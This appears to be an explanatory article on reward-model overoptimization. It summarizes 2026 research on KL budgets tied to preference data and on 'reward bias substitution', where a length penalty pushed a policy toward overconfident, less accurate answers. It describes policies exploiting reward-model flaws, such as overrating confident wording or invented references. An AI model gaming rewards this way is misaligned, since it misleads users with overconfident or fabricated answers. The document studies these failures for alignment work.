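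Developers can limit the damage from reward errors by optimizing less, but they need to know when to stop. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published by researchers at MIT in September 2026, relates the stopping point to the amount of preference data. In its simplified model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. For each prompt, a random fraction p of those responses is relevant. A comparison collected for one prompt helps more with another when the two prompts share more relevant responses.

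If people have made M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from the reference policy, the average gain in gold reward is at most

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both parts of the bound come from the normal distribution. A policy that stays within K nats of a reference policy with no information about rewards can gain at most s√(2K). The data impose the other limit, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of N normal draws is expected to be at most s√(2 log N) above average. The paper therefore recommends a KL budget near log(pM), since a smaller one would leave possible gains unused and a larger one would risk overoptimization.

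The paper doesn't apply the formula to subdomains, but the formula can give a rough idea of what a small subdomain can support. This example uses p = 1%, with 300,000 comparisons in the main domain and 3,000 in a subdomain, and assumes that only the subdomain's own comparisons help there.

| | Main domain | Subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| Limit set by the data | 8.7 nats | 4.1 nats |
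| Maximum gain | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| Equivalent number of best-of-n draws | about 16,000 | about 165 |

With a hundredth of the data, the supported budget falls by only 4.6 nats and the maximum gain by 31%, but the equivalent number of draws falls almost a hundredfold. A developer who chose the number of draws, n, for the main domain and used it everywhere would draw about 100 times too many responses in the subdomain.

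Staying within the smaller budget wouldn't make the subdomain safe, because the theory accounts for random labeling noise but not for consistent labeler mistakes. If one answer in a thousand contains invented references, and such answers always get the highest score, best-of-n with 165 draws returns one of them 15% of the time.

The experiments support the formula's dependence on data. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then measured the highest gold reward each could reach on 128 new prompts. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in every setting, though with the smallest reward models, a curve based on log M fitted about equally well. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of reinforcement learning. They also averaged over prompts, so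 they don't show whether the formula holds in a small subdomain.

### When fixing one bias strengthens another

A repair aimed at one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argued that when developers penalize one feature, optimization may shift to another that the reward model also overrates.

One experiment tested this with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. It used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with four random seeds per setting.

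| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for telling right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes. The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy became more confident because reward models score confident wording higher. But the length penalty also directly rewards leaving out words like "probably", since that shortens the answer.

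The damage was also local. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed a 15-point loss on open-ended questions. A test of sycophancy showed no significant change either.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. They construct four cases that would all receive the same score, because they share the same reward models, test data and true rewards, but that have different reference policies. After optimization, one repair succeeds, another succeeds but strengthens a different bias, and the other two fail.

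Their test of a published correction for length bias shows how this can happen. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward, measured over all responses together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers. For three of them, this bias was stronger than the original one. On GSM8K, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-n accuracy by 3.6 points.

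None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve had improved a policy's results, but their developers hadn't reported whether other biases grew. RewardExplainer's benchmark scores don't show whether other biases grew either. REFORM's tests did include policies, but they measured harmfulness, fluency and diversity, not confidence or sycophancy.

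Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a repaired reward model for best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two different reference policies. Developers should then compare the outputs with those from the original reward model, checking correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. This comparison can detect shifts only in the features they measure. For example, someone who had removed a length bias would have had no reason to count mentions of goblins. When developers can trace an unwanted habit to a specific reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins, they can remove that reward instead of adding a penalty.
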